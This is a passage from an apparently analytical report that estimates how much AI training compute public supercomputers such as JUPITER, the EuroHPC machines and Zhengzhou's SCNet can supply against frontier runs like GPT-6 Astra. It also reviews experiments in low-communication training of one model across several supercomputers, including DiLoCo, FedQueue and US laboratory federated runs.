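Epoch AI lists the same figure. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those, and headline sizes can mislead. Elon Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Converting those sizes into FLOP would also require the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens.

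The second formula gives the computing that a machine can supply:

*available compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds*

JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e, each with a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, a little below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume, the sum is:

*24,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

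By the first formula, this is enough to train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on about 27 trillion tokens. Utilisation is the least certain term. The total falls to 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 25% utilisation and rises to 8.3 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

Under the same assumptions, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. This figure can be used to convert grants of machine time into training runs.

### The largest known runs

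The largest known training run in 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ninety days on JUPITER would have supplied about an eighth of that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's estimates, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 90 days on JUPITER would supply about a fourteenth of this new record.

Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, would supply about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or three times what was used to train GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how long each machine would need to train some well-known models if it did nothing else. The estimate for GPT-3.5 comes from Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*.

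| Model | Year | Estimated FLOP | Days on all of JUPITER | Days on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 29 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 53 | 1.2 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 640 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 700 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1,310 | 29 |

The Colossus 2 column is an upper bound because three companies share the site, and Epoch AI notes that the buildings it counts as one data centre may not be networked together.

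The estimates are rough because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and training data, as in the first formula. If it lacks those details, it uses the second formula, with whatever is known about the chips and the training time. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an estimate that Epoch AI calls "confident" could be off by a factor of three either way, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were three times too high, 90 days on JUPITER would provide about a fifth of the model's training compute instead of a fourteenth.

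Estimates can also change a lot. Epoch AI's 2025 list gave a figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. This is almost exactly the JUPITER figure, but the list marked it as a low-precision estimate. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) included a guess that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less than the $500 million spent on Grok 4. If so, GPT-4.5 probably took several times more computing than the list shows, and JUPITER could not have trained it in 90 days.

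The figure for GPT-6 Astra fits what OpenAI and Nvidia have disclosed about the hardware. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, which were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. (The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, but each of those racks holds 72 GPUs.) Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 110,000 chips of this kind as 278,000 H100e, so OpenAI's 100,000 would be about 250,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation, they would need about four months for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a plausible length for such a run. Epoch AI may have used the same disclosure, though, so this is not independent confirmation.

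Some training runs may be larger than any that outsiders have been able to estimate. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven largest estimated runs all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, but Anthropic's best models could well belong among them.

### Why public users can't just train for longer

JUPITER could in theory match GPT-6 Astra by running for three and a half years, but training methods improve so fast that a team that started later would finish first. Epoch AI estimates that each year the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three, and chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the same money.

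A simple version of the calculation goes like this. A team wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and must choose its methods and chips when it starts. If it trains for L years, it gains computing in proportion to L but misses L years of progress. The value of the run is then proportional to

*L × e^(−gL),*

where g is the yearly rate of progress. This is largest when L = 1/g. With both kinds of progress, g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same result, with a range of 6 to 14 months.

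JUPITER's owners have already bought its chips, so only progress in methods limits how long a training run is worth continuing. That raises the limit to 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. Using all of JUPITER for 11 months would supply 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and no other scientist in Europe could use the machine during that time.

### What one project could get

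Ordinary grants provide several orders of magnitude less compute than a whole machine. A EuroHPC Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours, if the GPUs are H100s, comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is enough to train a respectable small model with 7 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The average American INCITE project, with just under a million H100-hours, gets about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what it took to train GPT-3.5. Training GPT-6 Astra took the equivalent of 750 million H100-hours, or 15,000 Fast Lane grants.

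A flagship project with political backing would get much more compute than the average project. If it got a quarter of JUPITER for 90 days, it could use at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than was used to train GPT-4.

Limits on job length would reduce this further. If JUPITER had Frontier's 12-hour limit, the run would need 180 consecutive jobs. Saving and reloading between jobs would take some time, but waiting in the queue would take more. With a six-hour wait before each job, the team would train for only two thirds of its 90 days, and the total would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the centre reserved nodes for the run, the team would avoid these waits, which would help as much as having 50% more chips.

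Unlike JUPITER, a pool usually has more than one type of chip, and a team whose software suits Nvidia chips may get much lower utilisation on AMD or Intel ones. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a company that trains at 8 bits can get up to twice as many FLOP from the same hardware. JUPITER's users could also do this, but Frontier's could not.

### All of EuroHPC, and Zhengzhou

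After JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machines are LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. LUMI has about 11,900 of the AMD chips that Frontier uses, Leonardo has about 13,800 Nvidia A100s, and MareNostrum 5 has about 4,500 H100s. Each machine provides between 4,000 and 5,000 H100e. With a generous allowance for the smaller and newest systems, the EuroHPC total is perhaps 37,000 to 45,000 H100e.

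| System | H100e at 16 bits | FLOP in 90 days at 35% | Share of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| All EuroHPC machines | 37,000–45,000 | 1.0–1.2 × 10²⁶ | 11–13% |
| SCNet core node, Zhengzhou | 25,000–50,000 | 0.7–1.3 × 10²⁶ | 7–14% |
| Solstice (planned) | About 250,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | About 70% |

Even if EuroHPC cleared every machine of other work, it would have about an eighth of the compute GPT-6 Astra needed. The second row is a theoretical total, because the machines are in different countries and a joint run would lose time exchanging results.

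Pooling the four largest machines could make training slower than using JUPITER alone. If a team gave each of the roughly 54,000 accelerators an equal share of the data, the faster chips would have to wait for Leonardo's, which run at about a third of an H100's speed. The pool would then perform like 18,000 H100s. Engineers can avoid this by giving slower chips less data, but that takes extra work, and the pool would still be at most about 1.6 times as fast as JUPITER.

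The AI Factories are supposed to increase EuroHPC's AI capacity fivefold. If that means five times the total above, all the machines together could do 5–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. But the new capacity will be spread over more than a dozen sites, so the largest run possible at any one site will grow by far less than fivefold.

The range for Zhengzhou is wide because nobody has published the speed of its chips, and two other uncertainties widen it further. The largest known job there used 45,000 of the 100,000 accelerators, which would cut the total to between 3 and 6 × 10²⁵. The 35% utilisation is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. At 20% utilisation, a job on 45,000 of the slower chips would reach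 only 1.7 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. The node's realistic capacity is therefore between just under one and about six times GPT-4's training compute.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, which is some evidence that large runs on Chinese chips are possible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. If Meituan's claim is true, a cluster with half as many cards as Zhengzhou can train a very large model, though not necessarily one near the frontier.

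Solstice, the planned machine at Argonne, is the only public system in the table that could repeat GPT-6 Astra's run in a reasonable time. Its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs are about what OpenAI used, so the run would again take around four months. This assumes that the Energy Department's partners give up their share of the machine, and that OpenAI's record is still a relevant benchmark when Solstice opens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for GPT-6 Astra's successor. A 90-day run on all of them would use about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

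Europe's Gigafactories look weaker by this measure. At €2 per H100-hour, the EU and the host country would buy 200 million hours at a large site over the first five years. Those hours would total 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

### Do the leading companies still need giant clusters?

All these comparisons assume that size matters. Glenn Lockwood, who helped support a massive training run at Microsoft and now works for the data storage company VAST, thinks it matters much less than it did. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he argues mostly from what happened at OpenAI after GPT-4.

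OpenAI and Microsoft built a huge machine to train GPT-4's successor. Lockwood doesn't name the resulting model, but it is clearly GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's ordinary model, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. Around the same time, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which learned to work through problems step by step. This model was far more successful, and Lockwood infers that it trained on a smaller, older machine. He concludes that clever training had replaced sheer size.

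He also has practical reasons. New chips fail in ways nobody has seen before, so specialists must watch a large run day and night. A run can also go wrong after several weeks, wasting all that work. In data on a couple of dozen commercial training runs, he found that people now preferred to train mid-sized models on mid-sized clusters for hours or days. He says companies still build giant sites mostly because of sunk costs. They planned the sites in 2023, and he says the sites were "designed to solve a problem that no longer exists".

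This would be good news for public computing, since JUPITER is a moderately sized cluster by commercial standards. Part of the argument is convincing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a big disaster. Epoch AI agrees that the new reasoning methods were very efficient. Before then, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, as on the later training that makes it useful. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods would let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

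But Epoch AI drew the opposite conclusion about the future. In September 2025 it argued that companies had concentrated on the later stage because it still used little computing. By one estimate, they were increasing that computing tenfold every four months, so the later stage would soon use as much as pre-training, and further growth would then require a bigger run overall. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra bears this out, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, the main method of the later stage. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to keep up with the growth of earlier GPT models. OpenAI got close to that total about a year late. Lockwood's view of the flagship models has not held up well, though he gave his talk in the spring,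 before the model came out, and called it part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial.

Sunk cost is also a weak explanation for the latest sites. The largest site's capacity has been doubling every seven months, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, the month GPT-4.5 came out, and the owner is still expanding it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If companies had learned in early 2025 that greater size wasn't worth the money, they would be unlikely to spend this much a year and a half later.

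However, a bigger site doesn't necessarily mean a bigger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of the capacity of the largest sites. Most of a giant site's capacity may well go to serving customers or running many smaller jobs. Lockwood is probably right that the typical training run is modest, and public users can do plenty of those. A three-day run on all of JUPITER would use about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as was used to train GPT-3.5.

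### The final run is only part of the cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
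| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is well supported because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 14 times the capacity of El Capitan.

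In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and half for research and development, including training. Half of its year-end total would be about 870,000 H100e, or 36 JUPITERs. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training of released models. Researchers test data mixtures and model designs on a small scale, and many attempts fail. This explains how GPT-5 could have a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 and still cost more to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

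Comparing final runs therefore makes the public machines look more capable than they are. If the flagship project with a quarter of JUPITER spent half its time on experiments, its final run would shrink from 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁴, or 0.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. The project could save some of that time by copying a published recipe, but then it would mostly repeat what others had already learned. It would also need the specialists whom Lockwood describes, and computing grants like NAIRR's don't pay salaries.

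A government could also rent computing, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so there is capacity to rent. But at €2 an hour, the final run of GPT-6 Astra would cost €1.5 billion, not counting experiments, and hourly prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

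### What better algorithms change

Better training methods help public users most with things that companies could already do. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the computing needed for a given result has since fallen by a factor of three each year, a team could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with

*2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3^3.75 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP.*

All of JUPITER could do this in about 11 hours, or roughly 270,000 H100-hours. That is too much for a Fast Lane grant but well within the average INCITE project. The rate of progress is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range is two to six times a year. At the slow end, the team would need about 1.3 million H100-hours, which is still possible on several public machines.

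Companies apply the same improvements to much larger runs, so better methods do not by themselves reduce the gap. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, GPT-6 Astra's developers still have 14 times the compute of a 90-day run on JUPITER. If companies keep the method secret for a year, the effective gap during that year is more than 40 times. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than the speed of the leading public machines.

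A university that wants to study how large models behave may not need to close this gap. It can start from an open-weight model that a company has already pre-trained and use its grant for the later training. A few years ago, later training took about 1% of a typical model's computing. At that share, a Fast Lane grant would be enough for the later training of a model whose pre-training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3.5's total. The leading companies now use a much larger share for later training, so a university trying to reproduce their reasoning methods at full scale would soon be short of computing again.

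## Experiments: training one model across several supercomputers

Researchers can now train one language model on supercomputers on different continents by letting each machine work alone for long stretches. On public machines, this hasn't yet worked better than using a single one. In the best-documented experiment, a Dutch and a Finnish supercomputer together took three and a half times as long as the Dutch one alone, and produced a worse model. Google has had much better results training models of up to 12 billion parameters across its own data centres.

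### Why distance slows training

The 140-gigabyte gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit line. Suppose two sites each need 5 seconds to compute a training step. If they swap gradients after every step and wait for them to arrive, their accelerators sit idle for

*11 ÷ (5 + 11) ≈ 69% of the time.*

If they swap only once every 500 steps, they wait 11 seconds in every 42 minutes, or 0.4% of the time.

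Many sites are connected at much less than 100 gigabits per second. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of connection. The first two rows come from the specifications of the best equipment on sale, and the last two from measurements.

| Connection | Speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | 800 gigabits per second per port | Up to 0.01 milliseconds |
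| Campuses up to about 40 km apart | 200 gigabits per second per port | 0.01–0.2 milliseconds |
| Rented servers in one cloud region | About 11 gigabits per second | About 1 millisecond |
| Rented servers in different regions | 1.4–5 gigabits per second | 30–100 milliseconds |

A company with enough money can lay or lease much faster fibre and keep training in the ordinary way. It can also divide the model between sites by layers. The first site runs the early layers and passes its intermediate results to the second, which runs the later layers and sends gradients back. Each training step involves many of these transfers, but they can happen while the accelerators work on the next piece of data. Chen and colleagues find this generally better than keeping a full copy of the model at each site, at least when the sites synchronise at every step. Their scheduling software cut training time by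 up to a third compared with ordinary schedules, which repeatedly leave the accelerators waiting for the slow link. Chips that split a single layer between them must exchange data far more often, so they have to be at the same site.

Public supercomputers rarely have dedicated fibre between them, so most experiments on them reduce how often the sites communicate.

### How low-communication training works

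The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the data. H is usually between a few dozen and a few hundred.
3. Each site subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it ended with, and sends the differences to a server.
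4. The server averages the differences. A site that processed more text counts for more.
5. The server uses the average to update the shared model and sends the new version back.

Exchanges between sites become rare, but training within each site works as usual, so each site still needs a fast interconnect for its own H steps.

In the version that Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, ran on three supercomputers, the server's update is

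*v′ = w + η (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …)*

*w′ = v′ + β (v′ − v)*

Here w is the shared model at the start of the round, Δ₁ is the first site's difference and p₁ is its share of the text. The first line moves the model part of the way towards the average, with η = 0.7. The second line adds momentum, an extra push in the direction the model has been moving from round to round, with β = 0.9. The value v is the result of the first line in the previous round.

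For example, take a single parameter that starts the first round at 1.00. Site A processes two thirds of the text and ends at 1.20, while site B processes one third and ends at 0.90. Then:

*average difference = ⅔ × 0.20 + ⅓ × (−0.10) = 0.10*

*v′ = 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 1.07*

*w′ = 1.07 + 0.9 × (1.07 − 1.00) ≈ 1.13*

Both sites begin the next round at 1.13. With β = 0 and η = 1, they would begin at 1.10, the plain average. In the original DiLoCo experiments, momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

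The method's main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart while the sites train separately, and the average of two good models may be worse than either. Raising H reduces traffic between the sites but gives the copies more time to drift.

Basic DiLoCo also leaves the network unused for most of the round, then sends the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while training continues (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It also shortens each number to 4 bits, so a 70-billion-parameter update fills 35 gigabytes and takes under 3 seconds to send on a 100-gigabit-per-second line.

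It may be possible to go lower than 4 bits, but the evidence is thin. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre. A tiny network trained to completion needed about 5 bits per number, while a 70-million-parameter language model worked with 1 bit early in its training. Nobody knows how many bits a large model needs near the end of training, when the changes are finer. Short outages did little harm, and missing 2% of rounds made no clear difference. But some transmitted bits set the scale for a whole block of numbers, so an error in one of them can change the whole block. When one in a million of these bits was wrong, the language model's training collapsed. A public network would therefore have to check those bits very carefully, even if it could check the rest less strictly.

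### One model on Snellius, LUMI and Frontier

Palanciyan and colleagues, at the Dutch computing centre SURF and at Oak Ridge, wanted to combine the small allocations that academics get at different centres. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on Snellius, the Dutch national machine, LUMI in Finland, and Frontier in Tennessee. The machines are up to 7,400 km apart, and Snellius has Nvidia H100s while the other two have AMD chips. The sites exchanged differences every 100 steps during the 20,000-step run.

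The team used very little of each machine. The run had one node with four accelerators at each site, or 12 accelerators in all. Frontier alone has about 38,000.

The results were clearly worse than those of ordinary training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the same amount of text and the same number of steps, Snellius alone reached a perplexity of 28.2 in 5 hours and 41 minutes, while Snellius and LUMI together reached 37.5 in 19 hours and 48 minutes. The three-site run reached 34.7.

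Some of the improvement with a third site may come from how the run ended. Frontier and LUMI trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius finished the run alone, so the last part was close to ordinary training at one site. The comparison also favors DiLoCo in one respect, because a higher learning rate improved the single-site model further, to 24.5.

#### Where the time went

Part of the delay came from the exchanges. The team measured these in a separate test with two groups of accelerators, both on LUMI:

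| Steps between exchanges | Computing per round | Overhead per round | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 seconds | 112 seconds | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,774 seconds | 107 seconds | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,602 seconds | 116 seconds | 3.1% |

The overhead of each exchange, which includes saving the model as well as sending it, stays at about 110 seconds because the model's size doesn't change. Less frequent exchanges therefore take up a smaller share of the run. But the 3% figure doesn't include Frontier's much longer connection, and no perplexity results show how much drift the less frequent exchanges caused. With 2,000 steps between exchanges, the sites would combine their work only ten times in the whole run.

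Snellius also had to wait for LUMI. When both sites did the same number of steps on similar amounts of data, Snellius finished about two minutes early and sat idle for 75% of the training phase. Giving it more data per step cut the idle time to 8%. This is an easy fix when the machines' speeds are stable, but the amount of data has to be readjusted whenever a different machine joins.

#### Sharing the data

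The team's best result concerns how to share out the text when machines come and go. If each site got a fixed third of the data at the start, a crash would remove a third of the data from the run, and a slow site could hold up the rest. Instead, the sites borrow small blocks from a coordinator:

1. A site asks for enough blocks to last until the next exchange.
2. It sends regular signals to show that it is still running.
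3. It saves its model, and only then reports the blocks as finished.
4. If the signals stop, the loan expires and the coordinator gives the blocks to another site.

In a three-site run of almost 24 hours, sites left four times. The coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or trained on twice. When Frontier's first job died with nine blocks still assigned to it, five went to LUMI and four to Frontier's next job. Frontier processed 5.5 times as much text as Snellius, a split nobody had planned. The system for assigning blocks looks ready for larger runs because it doesn't depend much on model size.

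When a site leaves, the server continues with whichever sites are still present, and takes the full step if only one remains. It rejects differences computed from an old version of the model, so a restarted job can't set the other sites back.

#### Choosing between queues

None of the three machines starts jobs on demand, so the team also built a planner to decide where to submit each job. It uses a command that returns the scheduler's estimate of when a job would start, without adding the job to the queue. These estimates are too pessimistic because they are based on every job ahead using all its requested time, so the planner shortens them. It then gives most of the work to the machines that will be free soonest.

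Palanciyan and colleagues calculate that starting on whichever machine is free, rather than waiting for every site, would finish a larger run on Snellius and LUMI 18–43% sooner. If one machine is busy for 40 hours and the other waits for it, the run takes 2.8 days, including about 27 hours of joint training. If the free machine starts at once, the run takes 2.3 days when that machine is LUMI and 1.6 days when it is Snellius.

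This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the sites never wait for each other and that each job starts as soon as the one before it ends. Even with no initial queue, LUMI would need 108 one-hour jobs, run four at a time, or about 27 consecutive rounds. A few minutes' wait before each round would add an hour or two, and half an hour's wait would add about 13 hours. In the case with the largest gain, Snellius finishes the whole run before LUMI is free, so the best plan is to train on Snellius alone.

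#### What the small model cannot show

The run took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the formula in the previous section. A EuroHPC Fast Lane grant would supply about 4,000 times as much. A run this small does not need a second supercomputer. The team describes cross-site training as "operational rather than competitive".

The exchange would also take much longer with a large model. Sending the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 95 seconds per round. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 100 times as big, so at the same speed each exchange would take over two and a half hours. Packing and sending the parameters more efficiently cut the overhead by only 8% in the team's tests, so the sites would need a far better connection or very long gaps between exchanges.

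On the other hand, the loss of quality may shrink as models grow, because Google's researchers find that DiLoCo does better relative to ordinary training at larger sizes. One small model trained on a few billion words isn't enough to show which effect is larger, and the team didn't test whether the model could answer questions or write code.

### The Energy Department's experiments

American laboratories have used many more accelerators, but mostly to adapt models that companies had already trained. They call this federated training, because the data stay at each site and only model updates travel. Their main aim is to learn from data that can't leave a laboratory, with extra computing power a secondary benefit.

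Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest published experiment in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 3.3 million chemistry exercises, with a different kind of exercise on each machine. The model was trained to predict chemical reactions on Aurora and to convert between different ways of naming a molecule on Perlmutter, in Berkeley. Frontier and Polaris, an older Argonne machine, handled the other exercises.

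The team used 64 nodes on each machine, except on Polaris, where one failed and left 63. Together the nodes had more than 1,700 GPUs if each accelerator in Aurora and Frontier counts as two, the way they appear to software, or 1,148 if each counts as one.

The machines trained for about 40 minutes at a time and combined their models eight times. The shared model's error on all the tasks, measured as test loss, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which was lower than the error of any single site's model. This shows that the method can combine knowledge from different sites, but the comparison is fairly easy because each single-site model was trained on only one kind of chemistry. The results don't include a model trained on all the data at one site, so they can't show how much training across distant sites reduced quality or added time.

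Memory caused some of the largest differences in speed. On 64 nodes, Perlmutter processed about 250 exercises per second with GPUs that have 40 gigabytes of memory, and 1,200 with otherwise similar GPUs that have 80. The model had to be split into more pieces to fit on the 40-gigabyte GPUs, which spent much of their time exchanging those pieces. Estimates of how long each site needed would have been badly wrong if they were based only on the number of GPUs.

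To run all four machines at once, the team had to reserve time on each. Li and colleagues write that this took extensive coordination with the operators and "does not scale". Without reservations, a simultaneous run would have been nearly impossible, because jobs of 64 nodes or more on Polaris have typically waited over 100 hours. The CosmoGrid astronomers had the same trouble around 2010. Networks have improved greatly since then, but researchers still have to negotiate with each centre.

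#### FedQueue

One response is to let sites join whenever their jobs start. Li, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *FedQueue*, designed a method in which the server combines updates at fixed times and gives each site less work if its queue is long:

*training time = length of a round − predicted wait − safety margin*

If a round lasts 40 minutes, with a predicted wait of 12 minutes and a margin of 2, the site trains for 26 minutes. If the site then waits 20 minutes, the server raises its prediction from 12 minutes to 16, halfway to the actual wait, and plans 22 minutes of training for the next round. An update that misses the deadline still counts in the next round, but with two thirds of its normal weight, because it started from an older model.

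The team tested this on the same four supercomputers and the same chemistry exercises, with two nodes per machine and ordinary queues. After 17,000 seconds (nearly five hours), the better version of FedQueue reached a loss of 0.366. The best of four existing methods reached 0.435, and the standard one, which waits for every site, reached 0.455. Of the 44 updates, 32 arrived in time and the other 12 were one round late. This is encouraging, but queues change from hour to hour and the methods ran at different times, so luck may explain part of the difference.

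The 60% speedup that FedQueue is also known for comes from a different test, which used simulated queues and a small model that recognises handwritten digits. In that test, FedQueue was 60% faster than the slowest competing method and 37% faster than the standard one.

Typical waits in the real test were only 8 to 17 minutes because the jobs were so small. FedQueue can plan around waits that short, but it can't do much about the 100-hour wait that a job large enough to train a serious model might face. Such a job would still need a reservation or a much higher place in the queue.

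#### The weapons laboratories

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons, have worked with larger models. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the laboratories continued training Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers, divided evenly among the three sites. They have since used the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, to train models on private data held at all three sites.

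That is good evidence that the method is useful to institutions with secrets, but weaker evidence about training at scale. The published speeds are for the 8-billion-parameter model on up to 32 nodes, and measure how well the work spread within each machine, not between the laboratories.

Memory was the first problem with the largest model. Kotevska and colleagues report that one copy took about 130 GB "in 32-bit precision", but this must be a mistake, because 70 billion parameters fill 280 GB at 32 bits. At 16 bits they fill 140 GB, or about 130 in the slightly larger gigabytes that computers often use. Even 130 GB was too much for the login nodes, the small shared computers through which users reach a supercomputer and which here passed the models between sites. The laboratories solved this by compressing the updates and sending them in pieces.

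The next problem was that most existing software makes every site wait until all the others have finished. This waiting wasted more time than anything else in the larger runs. The laboratories now want methods that let each site continue at its own pace.

### China's claim of 98% efficiency

In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, a research network with 55,000 km of optical links between 40 cities. Its director, Liu Yunjie, told a state newspaper that computing centres connected by it reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025). The press reports don't explain what the 98% measures or name a training run. If the figure applied to ordinary training on any model, SCNet's scattered machines could work almost like one.

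The facility is a network and has no large stock of accelerators of its own. It gives data packets fixed time slots so that delays are predictable. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* notes that the network's early demonstrations mainly involved moving data and controlling traffic.

The best-described demonstration moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours. That works out at

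*72 × 10¹² × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 gigabits per second,*

which is very good for a shared network over that distance. Liu compared it with 699 days on the traditional internet. But a transfer that takes 699 days runs at less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, so the comparison makes the improvement look far bigger than it would for a laboratory with a decent line.

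Liu also said that training an AI model with around 100 billion parameters across several places takes over 500,000 rounds, and that the network cuts each round to about 16 seconds (China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025)). At that pace the whole run would last about three months. But 16 seconds is exactly how long it takes to send 100 billion 16-bit numbers at 100 gigabits per second, so Liu may have been describing a calculation of the transfer time and not a real training step. If the sites did exchange that much at every step and waited for the transfer to finish, they would reach 98% efficiency only if the computing took about 13 minutes per step.

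Network researchers in the same province were more cautious a few months earlier. 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper led by Purple Mountain Laboratories, complain that Chinese organisations announce cross-site training but disclose few details. Engineers still set up nearly all such runs by hand. According to the white paper, no system anywhere could yet automatically spread one training job over centres with different owners, chips and locations. Its own modest goal is to help ordinary companies adapt existing models, which might take a few dozen cards for three days. The white paper includes tests of its own system, and the 98% may come from work like this, but the press reports don't connect the two.

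#### China Telecom's tests

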